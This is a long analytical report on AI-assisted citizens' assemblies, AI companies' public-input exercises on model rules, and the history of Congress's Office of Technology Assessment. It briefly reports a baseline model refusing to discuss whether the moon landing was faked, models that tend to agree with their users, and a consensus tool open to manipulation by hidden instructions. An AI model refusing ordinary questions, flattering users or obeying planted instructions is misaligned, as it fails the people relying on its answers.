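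Even some supporters of AI-assisted deliberation accept that people need time to deliberate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue in *Position* (2026) that deliberation is "inherently slow", and that organisers who rush the work of understanding other people's views lose the changes of mind that make it valuable. They want AI to help people find information, but not to think for them. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes handing deliberation to AI representatives, starts from the same limit on speed. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

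### Reasons and changes of mind

There is some evidence that the reasons people give in these discussions matter. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links transcripts to opinion surveys for 617 people in 116 groups. When members spoke in favour of a proposal, their group tended to move towards it afterwards, and the link was stronger when they justified their views well. Whether an argument was new made no such difference. This is a correlation, and a language model helped to code the 6,232 statements, but it is what one would expect if members were weighing reasons rather than just following whoever talked most. It is also weak evidence that a group may lose little by hearing fewer arguments, provided members have time to explain them properly.

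Members don't have to change their minds for a deliberation to succeed. Lindell, in *Internal dynamics at work*, treats the quality of the discussion as crucial to legitimacy and looks for evidence that it helped members gain knowledge and confront different perspectives. Somebody who hears the best case against pausing AI and still wants a pause has deliberated. So neither critics nor organisers can prove whether a short assembly worked by counting how many members changed their minds.

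Legitimacy also has sources other than deliberation. People accept most laws because an elected parliament passed them, even if few of its members read the bill closely. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) lists six values that democratic institutions serve: equal standing, control over those who hold power, participation in public life, conciliation between opposing interests, the chance to change one's preferences by meeting other people, and better decisions through collective intelligence. A weekend assembly might give its members little chance to change their preferences but still give them equal standing. It would deliberate less well than a year-long assembly, but its conclusions could still be more legitimate than a decision made by a company's managers alone. Landemore's defence of an imperfect first draft depends on that comparison.

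### How many days members need

The OECD says that to make informed recommendations, assembly members should meet in person for at least four full days, unless organisers can justify a shorter time, and should have time between meetings to learn and reflect. Its reason is that most policy problems are complex. The advice is sensible, but it does not show that a three-day assembly fails.

Deliberative polls, a format developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, usually take a weekend, about half the OECD's minimum. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants a balanced briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants regularly learn a good deal and change some of their opinions. Enríquez and colleagues also cite evidence that deliberation reduces hostility between political opponents, and that the effect lasts.

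A weekend therefore seems long enough for people to reach considered judgements on questions that somebody else has written. But participants in a deliberative poll fill in the final questionnaire individually, whereas an assembly that sets a safety threshold has to write the rule and settle disagreements about it. It is also hard to tell whether the discussion or the briefing changed participants' minds, because they all get both. If the briefing was the main cause, assembly members could do much of their learning at home before a short meeting.

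American panels called Citizens' Initiative Reviews offer a rare comparison between longer and shorter deliberation. Each brings together 20 to 24 people to study a proposal on the ballot and write a statement for other voters. The first four, held from 2010 to 2012, lasted five days. Organisers then cut the length to three and a half days to control costs. In surveys at fifteen reviews, length was related to many of the members' ratings of the process and its results. But other things changed too. The shorter reviews all came later, and several of them had no official standing, which may affect how seriously members take the work.

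South Korea's health insurance service went much further, holding two one-day workshops for 30 people, with about two hours of information in the morning and two hours of debate in the afternoon, according to *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops*. Four hours is 13% of the 30 hours Involve's standard requires for a citizens' assembly. That could be enough to choose between two ways of charging for a treatment, but it is hardly enough to decide what society wants from AI. The evaluators of Climate Assembly UK thought even four weekends were too few for climate change.

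The time members need therefore depends on the size of the question, and a government in a hurry can ask a smaller one. Members might be able to decide in a weekend whether a waiting period for new models should last 60 or 90 days. They would probably need longer to decide how much work people want AI to take over.

### Time that organisers can save

Better administration could have taken 38 weeks off Climate Assembly UK without reducing its members' discussion time, so critics are wrong that organisers can only save time by cutting discussion. But they would be right about a similar assembly that had to finish within two months, because its four weekends and the gaps between them would fill nearly all of that time.

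Some of the work outside the meetings also protects legitimacy, such as replacing members who drop out and agreeing on a fair briefing. Organisers can book a hall and type up a recording as fast as they like, because legitimacy doesn't depend on how long these tasks take.

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI tools in a similar way, by whether people keep an ability once the tool is gone. Someone who trains with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it, but someone who always lets a chatbot weigh the evidence may get worse at weighing it. Chwalisz and her colleagues, who work with DemocracyNext, think an assembly should make its members better at deliberating as well as produce a recommendation.

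On this test, using AI for transcription, translation, captions and scheduling loses almost nothing. Having it write a first summary or shorten a list of questions for experts does lose something, because members could have done some of that work themselves, but the time saved may be worth it. Chwalisz and colleagues reject handing over facilitation, the personal encounter between members, or making sense of a discussion. One facilitator told them that grouping ideas into themes "is the heart of the process". Others noticed that the energy in the room dropped when AI did it.

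The multilingual assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, shows how a summary can help. Its 40 members deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each received an AI summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed, so they could all work from the same starting point.

Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they reason mostly by deduction because researchers have not tested many of these tools. They cite an experiment in which people who had ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading performed worse once the help stopped. But an assembly can be useful without training its members. If a dangerous model is due out in two months, most people would probably accept a sound recommendation from members who learned few new skills. Chwalisz and colleagues hypothesize that a decision is also more legitimate when members exercise these abilities.

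### Workshops that added friction

Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, used AI to slow discussion down. In October and November 2024 they held workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin for about 70 people in total. The subject was how the European Union could help workers as AI changes the labour market. Participants could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, but the designers put several obstacles, or "frictions", in their way:

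- The whole group had to agree on each question. A facilitator then typed it in and showed everyone the answer.
- Each participant took a 30-question quiz and received one of eight labels, such as "technology skeptic", which affected how the chatbot framed its answers. Online services usually hide this kind of profiling.
- The chatbot's 30 sources were visible, and participants could choose which of them it used.
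- It answered in one-page policy papers with a deliberately flat, official tone.

Participants had to agree on a question, so they discussed what they wanted to know instead of going straight to solutions, as they might have otherwise. Many complained that the labels were crude and divisive. Participants in Kraków distrusted government sources, while some in Madrid were uneasy about the news media. Participants also pointed out flaws in the one-page answers and did not treat them as conclusions.

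This is weak evidence that friction improves decisions. The participants included policymakers, economics students and technology workers, and they were not chosen by lot. Ohren and colleagues relied on field notes and facilitators' accounts, and had no workshop without frictions for comparison. The frictions also made some discussions slower and harder to run.

But the workshops show that a short meeting can include a deliberate pause. Two lasted two and a half hours and the other two five hours. An organiser could save months on procurement and still have a group spend 20 minutes agreeing on what to ask a chatbot.

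### Who agrees to take part

Using AI to save time could put people off joining. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, call this effect the "AI penalty". In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas to mirror the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberation, picked at random from twelve. AI did three and humans did the other three. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality of the process.

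When AI did the task, their interest was 0.30 points lower (the overall average was 3.95) and their rating of quality was 0.29 points lower (the average was 4.16). Both effects are modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). In an analysis that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had not planned in advance, people particularly disliked having AI summarise contributions, organise arguments or combine opinions, which are the tasks supporters of faster deliberation most want it to help with. People minded less when AI checked facts.

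The penalty was small or absent among people who saw large benefits and few risks in AI. This difference would be a serious problem for an assembly about AI. Suppose half the population is worried about AI, and 4% of worried people accept an invitation, compared with 6% of everyone else. Only 40% of the volunteers would be worried, so the assembly would start out more favourable to AI than the population. Organisers could correct this imbalance by choosing members partly for their views on AI, much as Climate Assembly UK took account of people's concern about climate change. But the worried people who volunteered might still be less worried than those who declined.

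These were reactions to hypothetical events in one country. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people who actually used an AI mediator preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Experience may therefore reduce the penalty, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people have to decide whether to join before they have any.

Slow deliberation also discourages people from taking part. A parent or shift worker may be able to spare one weekend but not four, so a shorter assembly could represent the population better. In the German survey, income and having young children made no clear difference to people's interest in participating, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suspect that time and money matter more when people actually have to spend them.

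### Information, minority views and public scrutiny

Organisers in a hurry may ask a language model to write the briefing. For an assembly on AI, that model would probably come from a company with an interest in the result. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that models have political and cultural biases and tend to agree with their users. Supporters of speed can reply that experts on different sides could prepare most of the evidence in advance and only update it when a decision comes up. A list of sources that members can challenge, like the one in the friction workshops, would also help.

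Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI models' summaries of discussions systematically underrepresented minority perspectives and changed with the order of the contributions. Lazar and Manuali argue that this matters because a summary could leave out the only good idea in a consultation, or the few people who explain how a policy would seriously harm them.

Supporters of speed can fairly point out that human summarisers are biased too. Lazar and Manuali agree, but they think different people's biases partly cancel out, while one model could repeat the same bias across thousands of consultations. Their evidence covers models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. After participants criticised its first draft, the Habermas Machine gave minorities more than their proportional share of influence. Organisers could also run a summary several times with the contributions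 in different orders and check for points that appear in only some versions. This would take minutes, so it's no reason to slow deliberation down.

People outside the assembly also need time. If an assembly opens on Friday and votes on Sunday, a campaign group that finds a mistake in the briefing will struggle to tell the members before they vote. Organisers can help by publishing the evidence weeks ahead and inviting corrections while they are still recruiting. They can also use software whose code anyone can inspect, such as Polis. A slow process can be just as hard to scrutinise if nobody publishes anything. The official documents from the two South Korean workshops remain closed to the public.

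### Why the losing side should accept the result

Almost everybody affected by the decision will have missed the discussion, however good it was. When Climate Assembly UK met, tens of millions of other people did not learn from its sessions or offer reasons of their own. These people, especially those who dislike the assembly's conclusions, need some other ground for accepting them, such as knowing that the selection was fair and that they can check how members reached the result.

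Lazar and Manuali want to keep large language models (LLMs) "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". Someone who loses a majority vote can see how the votes produced the result. When a computer combines people's rankings by a published rule, anyone can run the rule again. But if an LLM generates a consensus from everyone's opinions, nobody can inspect how it got there, and a second run might give a different answer. The model might be biased, or somebody might have manipulated it with hidden instructions. The losing side would therefore have little reason to accept the result.

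Lazar and Manuali also doubt that AI removes the main obstacle to deliberation. They think any shortage of facilitators matters less than voters' reluctance to spend long hours deliberating. They suspect that some consensus statements win approval by being vague, and that low-stakes experiments make compromise look too easy. They would rather use language models in the informal public sphere, where people discuss politics and look for information. The models could translate, moderate online discussions and help people find reliable sources.

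*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) warns that using language models always involves some trade-off with legitimacy, and favors other algorithms even when they perform worse. It makes an exception where legitimacy matters less, as in frequent, low-stakes decisions. Decisions about whether to release a frontier model are too infrequent and too important to qualify.

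Letting AI draft and people vote answers much of the objection. The Habermas Machine works roughly this way, since participants choose the final statement. But whoever writes the options still has power over the result. Suppose 60 of an assembly's 100 members would prefer a strict rule on new models to a mild one. If the AI drafts only the mild rule and the alternative is no rule, the mild one might pass with 90 votes. The count would be transparent, but the 60 would have had no chance to vote for the strict rule. Members therefore need the right to add and amend options, and enough time to use it.

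*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) offers evidence that AI can help people accept decisions they dislike. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences of policy issues, and a display showed them alongside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, those who explored the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and understood other people's views better, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their preferences.

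That is encouraging, but it measures whether people felt a decision was legitimate. Lazar and Manuali ask whether people have good reason to feel that way, and they may not. Ohren and colleagues report that research from the project behind the friction workshops found that people often trust AI too much, especially when it sounds like an expert.

### Evidence that could change minds

An experiment on the length of deliberation could change minds on both sides. Researchers might draw 60 groups by lot, give them all the same briefing and the same question about AI, and randomly assign 20 groups to deliberate for two days, 20 for four and 20 for eight. They would then test what members knew, compare the groups' recommendations and ask those on the losing side whether they accepted the result. They could also describe the process to people who had taken no part and ask what they thought of it.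 If the two-day groups did as well as the longer ones, critics would have little reason to insist on four days for that kind of question. If the eight-day groups regularly reached the opposite conclusion from the two-day groups, supporters of speed should stop presenting the quick result as a considered judgement.

An organiser could test the AI penalty during ordinary recruitment. About 5.8% of Climate Assembly UK's 30,000 letters produced a volunteer. If half the letters for a similar assembly said that AI would summarise the discussions, the organiser could reliably detect a fall in the volunteering rate from 5.8% to 5%. A short questionnaire would show whether the missing volunteers were mostly people worried about AI. If they were, supporters of faster deliberation would have good reason to leave AI out of the discussions, even when it would save time.

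Tessler and colleagues leave open whether AI-mediated deliberation would make people feel better represented, and whether participants would misrepresent their views to steer the result. The critics' case would be stronger if participants in a real dispute learned to steer it this way. Chwalisz and colleagues might worry less about AI summaries if members who had used them could later make sense of a discussion just as well on their own.

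High trust in AI would probably not persuade Lazar and Manuali, because people can trust a procedure without good reason. They would need a language model that turns people's views into a verdict in a way anyone could inspect, repeat and challenge, and they doubt that one will ever exist. Their argument is still compatible with using AI to summarise public comments, if it becomes accurate enough and people make the decision themselves.

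## Did public input reach AI companies in time to matter?

AI companies have consulted the public about AI at least eight times since 2023, using several quick methods. Where the start and release dates are both public, results came out six to eight months after the forum or project began, sooner than a full citizens' assembly could have reported. Yet outsiders can trace very few changes in any AI model to these consultations.

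Public input can fail to influence a company because it arrives after the decision, it is too vague to act on, or the company is free to ignore it. Slower releases and faster assemblies can help only when the problem is lateness. They would not have helped if the company would have ignored the same advice a year earlier.

Five of the exercises have fairly complete dates:

| Exercise | Began | Participants | Results came out | Purpose | Traceable change |
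|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI | May 2023 | Ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants | January 2024 | To find ways of consulting the public about AI | A new team at OpenAI, but no known rule for a model |
| Collective Constitutional AI, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 2023 | 1,002 American adults | October 2023 | To write rules for an experimental model | The experimental model, and one principle for Claude 3 in March 2024 |
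| Meta's forum on chatbots | October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | April 2024 | To inform Meta's principles for chatbots | None known |
| Meta's forum on AI agents | October 2024 | 887 people in five countries | April 2025 | To inform how Meta's agents treat users | None known |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey | By February 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | August 2025 | To revise OpenAI's rules for its models | Some new wording, including on political content |

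### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has come closest to public deliberation. It runs its Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab as deliberative polls, the format Fishkin developed. According to Meta, polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country, and participants talk online in groups of eight to ten with an AI moderator.

In 2022, a pilot forum asked 257 people in five countries about climate misinformation. Later that year, a much larger forum brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in the metaverse, Meta's virtual reality worlds. Neither forum was about AI models. Meta credits the larger one with a "direct role" in its decision to offer "mute assist", which detects speech automatically in public virtual spaces. Meta names a specific product but gives no date for the change, and it may have been planning the feature anyway.

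At the October 2023 forum, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States gave their views on what principles should guide chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) reported the results the following April in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Those six months cover only the time after the forum, a stage that took Climate Assembly UK 17 weeks. Meta could presumably see the survey answers much sooner.

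It was less clear what Meta would do with the answers. Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company was releasing the answers so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit too. A few months earlier, a Meta representative had told Democracy Technologies that the commitment was "very real" but that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its system. The parliamentary committees behind Climate Assembly UK had also made the mistake of starting a deliberation without a plan for its conclusions.

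By the next forum, in October 2024, users had begun to explore AI agents, which carry out tasks for people as well as answering them, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Meta therefore used the forum to ask 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how agents should behave. In November 2025 it took part in another forum on agents, with 503 people in India and the United States.

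The shift from chatbots to agents within a year is weak evidence that deliberation is too slow. People kept using chatbots after agents appeared, so the 2023 advice still applied to a product with a huge number of users. Meta also consulted the public about agents twice in 13 months, while companies were still working out what agents were for.

Vague advice is a more likely problem. Meta chooses topics that affect an entire category of its rules, "not just a single product". Participants who discuss a whole category will tend to give general advice, and it is hard to tell later whether a designer followed it. Meta says the findings may influence several decisions over a long period. That could well be true, but outsiders can't distinguish slow influence from no influence.

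### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic already trained its models on a constitution, a written list of principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small number of developers mostly set such principles, with little opportunity for the public to weigh in.

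The experiment is the best documented of the eight exercises. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned public votes into a working model:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to mirror the American population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.
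2. Participants voted on short statements in Polis, and could add their own after 30 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant ideas, which left 275 statements.
3. Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by the product of the groups' rates of agreement and took the highest until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
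4. They reworded each statement as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. In training, a model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, an AI judge picked the answer that better fitted a principle, and further training made answers of that kind more likely.

The researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution, so any systematic difference between the two should come from the rules. They measured social bias with questions that leave out the information needed to answer. A question might describe a young man and his grandfather and ask which of them struggled with a phone, and a biased model would pick the grandfather. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine areas tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It scored almost the same as the other model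 in language (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%).

The rules also changed how the model handled controversy. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model matched the spread of American opinion slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Americans had asked for an impartial chatbot, and Huang and colleagues think the match was worse because the model more often declined to give an opinion.

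*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to majority rule. Participants did outvote one another, but the scoring was much stricter than a simple majority. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so a statement needed roughly 85% support in both groups. A statement liked by everyone in the large group and 70% of the small group would have scored 0.70 and failed. The organisers had more power than the majority. They decided what counted as irrelevant, and they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution alone could not give a model the means to do so.

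Anthropic announced the results in October 2023. The public's model remained an experiment, but one principle from the public reached a commercial product less than five months later. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it credited this research in the model card for a new principle on respect for disability rights. This is the clearest documented case of a principle moving from a public vote to a widely used model.

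### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started in May 2023 by offering outsiders grants to develop new ways to consult the public about AI's behaviour. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. In January 2024 it reported on their work and announced a new team to continue it. Four months later it published the first Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

The timing was good, but the ten teams had mostly produced prototypes, which give rulebook writers little to copy. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

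OpenAI tried a more direct method in 2025. It said that pilot studies with around 1,000 people were already under way in February, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of its survey on 27 August. If those pilots were the start of the same project, it took at least six months. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

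OpenAI asked participants to judge specific answers rather than propose general principles. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on subjective matters and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time, though random rankings would have scored 50% if OpenAI counted how often both put two answers in the same order. The model had also been trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' than the Spec's text alone would have.

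Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers drafted changes to the Spec from them, partly by hand and partly with a reasoning model, and took these through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists three outcomes:

- **Adopted.** The new wording makes clear that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them.
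- **Rejected.** Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI thought the risk of large-scale individual targeting was too great.
- **Deferred.** A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted better safeguards before allowing it.

OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored political content. Participants compared the answers to each prompt without having to consider wider effects on society, and a single persuasive letter looks harmless unless someone considers the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also expresses doubt that people can fully weigh safety in a brief ranking exercise. A citizens' panel could have heard about the danger and considered it, but OpenAI's staff weighed it instead, and the company did not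 take its final proposals back to the participants.

The company also warned that it would be less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. Users and developers cannot override the rules at the top, so the public had the least influence over the strictest limits.

The survey was slow by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a six-month survey cannot inform a version due in three months. By the time the results came out, some of the answers participants had ranked also predated OpenAI's newer approach to safety. But OpenAI revises the Spec repeatedly, so advice that misses one version can still reach the next. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a February 2025 revision that drew on outside feedback about the May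 2024 version.

### The constitution and Model Spec of 2026

Both companies published major new rulebooks in 2026. Anthropic's came out in January, about 27 months after the company announced the results of Collective Constitutional AI. That was enough time to hold nearly two full citizens' assemblies, one after the other. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the rulebook, with input from the model and a few outside experts but none from the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

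Anthropic could also reach its users quickly. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of them, in 159 countries and 70 languages, in one week. The interviews covered how people used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The answers were useful for product design but gave little guidance on what a model should refuse to do. The participants were customers who agreed to be interviewed, so they did not represent any country's population.

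Leaving the public out of the drafting can reasonably be defended. The new constitution explains at length why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the 2023 exercise produced a list of short instructions. A thousand people can vote on short instructions much more easily than they can write a coherent argument together. But Anthropic could have shown a draft to a citizens' panel and published its reply to their criticisms. A ten-week delay would have been modest for a company that sets its own timetable.

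OpenAI's revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The company reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them.

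OpenAI does not appear to have run another large survey for this revision. In March it had listed public feedback among its regular sources of changes, along with problems its staff noticed, new safety policies and new products. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Some public influence may have carried over from 2025, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

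No frontier company seems to have run a new exercise on this scale in the second half of 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), published in November, found little independent guidance for companies that want to write a rulebook, and offered its own.

### Lateness, vagueness and company discretion

There is little sign that public input had more effect when it arrived before a decision than after it, as it should have if lateness were the main cause of its weak influence. OpenAI had its grant teams' reports four months before the first Model Spec, and Anthropic had the public's constitution more than two years before it rewrote its own, but neither input seems to have had much influence on the document that followed. The 2025 survey was too slow for any particular version of the Spec, yet it still changed some of the Spec's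 wording.

Vagueness is a more serious problem. One statement from the 2023 exercise, "AI should be humanity's helpers", gives an engineer almost nothing to build. Huang and colleagues accept that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, instructions to be as helpful as possible and to avoid uncertain claims both sound sensible, but they conflict when a worried patient asks what a lump might be.

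Companies can avoid much of this vagueness by asking better questions. OpenAI's participants chose between actual answers, and the researchers could turn their choices into a specific sentence in the Spec. But participants did not have to weigh the wider consequences of their choices, for example on political messages. A longer process could give members both examples to judge and time to discuss what would happen if a model gave the same answer to everyone. Huang and colleagues suggest improving their own method with examples of model behaviour and more deliberation.

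The companies' freedom to ignore the results is the best-supported cause. They had this freedom in every exercise, even when the input was specific and arrived in time. They chose or approved the questions, decided which answers were workable, and did not have to reply in writing. The case of tailored political content shows this freedom most clearly, although OpenAI probably used it well and gave its reason in public. Anthropic's constitution is stronger evidence, because the company did not ask for public input even though it had a tested method and plenty of time.

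Public input may also have changed little because the public already mostly agreed with the companies. About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, and OpenAI's survey found agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. A company that asks 1,000 people to check its rules and finds that they like most of them has learned something, even if it changes only one sentence. This explanation works less well for the other half of the public's ideas, of which only the principle on disability rights is documented as having reached Claude.

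The companies also wrote most of this record themselves. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, but outsiders may not be able to see some of them. If companies had to answer each recommendation publicly by a deadline, as the Scottish Government did for its climate assembly, readers could check such claims. Companies could still reject recommendations.

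### Rules for a model, and the decision to build it

Deciding how a model should behave matters less than deciding whether to build or release it. A citizens' panel could write excellent rules about honesty, privacy and political balance, and a model that followed all of them could still replace a large share of office workers or give its owner a dangerous lead over everyone else. Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover a company's governance decisions and could do harm by distracting people from them.

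In an early exercise in June 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to rank the risks of AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says the ranking would inform tests of models and the criteria for releasing them. Nobody appears to have traced any later decision to release or delay a model to that ranking.

The larger decisions have mostly gone ahead without public input. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how President Trump brought the heads of the frontier companies to Washington in late September 2026, where they signed a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. A few weeks earlier, he had threatened criminal and regulatory action against companies that tried to slow AI development. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were building a Standards Authority for Frontier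 AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Austin objects that executives and officials settled these matters in private and answered to no one.

Lateness matters more here. A ten-week citizens' panel could not have advised on an agreement that came together within a few weeks, even if the White House had wanted its advice. But the founders of the new standards body will have to keep revising its tests as models improve. They could commission a panel on how much risk is acceptable when releasing a model, and have its answer before the next revision.

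The companies' exercises therefore provide little evidence about whether faster deliberation would affect a release. Nearly all of them dealt with rules that a company can rewrite a few months later, and late advice does the least harm in such cases. In a fair test, a company would consult the public about a particular model before releasing it, and would state beforehand which answer would make it delay the release.

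## Did technology assessment keep pace with deployment?

A legislature can turn good advice that an AI company might ignore into law. Several legislatures have set up permanent bodies to advise them on new technologies before those technologies spread. These bodies practise technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. The best known was the American Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked for Congress from 1972 to 1995.

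### How OTA worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mainly because members were tired of relying on the president's experts for advice about projects such as supersonic aircraft and missile defences. Representative Emilio Daddario, who first proposed the idea, also wanted early warning of technology's side effects, especially on the environment. Critics mocked the idea as "technology arrestment", according to Gregory Kunkle's 1995 history, reprinted in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Daddario replied that the new body would inform Congress but not regulate anything. OTA therefore started work without any power to delay a technology.

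The Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy* sets out how a study proceeded:

1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for it. OTA's board or director could also start one, but in practice the committees chose nearly all the subjects.
2. Staff checked whether OTA could answer the question and whether both parties were interested. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties.
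3. If the board approved, OTA appointed an advisory panel of experts and people from affected groups. The panel met two or three times while staff and contractors gathered evidence.
4. Staff wrote a draft and sent it to outside reviewers, sometimes as many as a hundred.
5. The board checked that OTA had considered all the relevant interests, and authorised publication.

After its first assessment, OTA stopped recommending policies and only described the options and their likely consequences. Its panels did not include citizens chosen by lot, so it supported deliberation among legislators more than among the public.

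A full study took one to two years. In 1994, Peter Blair, an assistant director, put the typical time at 18 to 24 months and the direct costs at about $500,000. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* gives an average of 18 months. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills not passed by then expire. Even a committee that requested an 18-month study on the first day of a Congress would have had only six months left to use the result.

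### Reports that came after the vote

Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that OTA too often produced "reports that came well after the decisions had been made". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes another writer who called slowness probably the most frequent criticism of OTA, from supporters as well as opponents. In OTA's early years, though, critics had complained that it produced too many short analyses.

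OTA's defenders reply that full reports were only part of its work, since staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote short papers. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Blair recalls that OTA finished an assessment on the Clean Air Act while Congress was debating the act in the late 1980s. Both sides of the committees then asked OTA's staff to model how particular provisions would affect individual states. This help was probably more useful than the report, and it arrived in days or weeks because the staff had already done the slow research for the assessment.

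OTA sometimes reported before Congress acted. In the 1980s it studied whether the electricity system would break down if Congress allowed more competition, and concluded that it would not if the change was made carefully. Congress opened the wholesale market to more competition in 1992. The evidence for both early and late reports consists mostly of recollections like these, so it is hard to tell how many reports came too late for the votes they were meant to inform.

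OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to start studies earlier. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, he drew up a list of priority subjects that included space technology and the effects of technology on jobs. Several board members also chaired committees, and they resisted the plan because each study on the list would use staff they wanted for their own requests. Kunkle concludes that Congress's tight control made OTA more an agency that answered requests than an independent source of early warning. OTA was often late partly because the people it served preferred answers to their immediate questions.

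### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans, who had promised to cut Congress's own spending, took control of both houses in January 1995. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), praised its staff but argued that other agencies could do the same work. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

Blair gives three reasons for the closure. First, OTA had served committee leaders and won few supporters among ordinary members, so when about a third of the membership changed, the newcomers had no reason to defend it. Second, closing it let Republicans say that they had abolished an entire agency, although it used only about 1% of Congress's budget. Third, OTA was slow. Some Republicans also thought it was biased, especially because of its work on missile defence. The closure is weak evidence that assessment was too slow to be useful,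 because a faster OTA would still have lacked supporters among the new members.

The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment remains in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

### GAO's assessments

Since 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has done some of OTA's old work. Its science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), it can advise a member of Congress within 24 hours, and it produces two-page introductions called Spotlights in three months. It published 32 full technology assessments between 2019 and early 2025, and often starts them without a request. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of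 parliamentary technology assessment bodies, GAO designs its full assessments to take no more than 12 months from the start of work.

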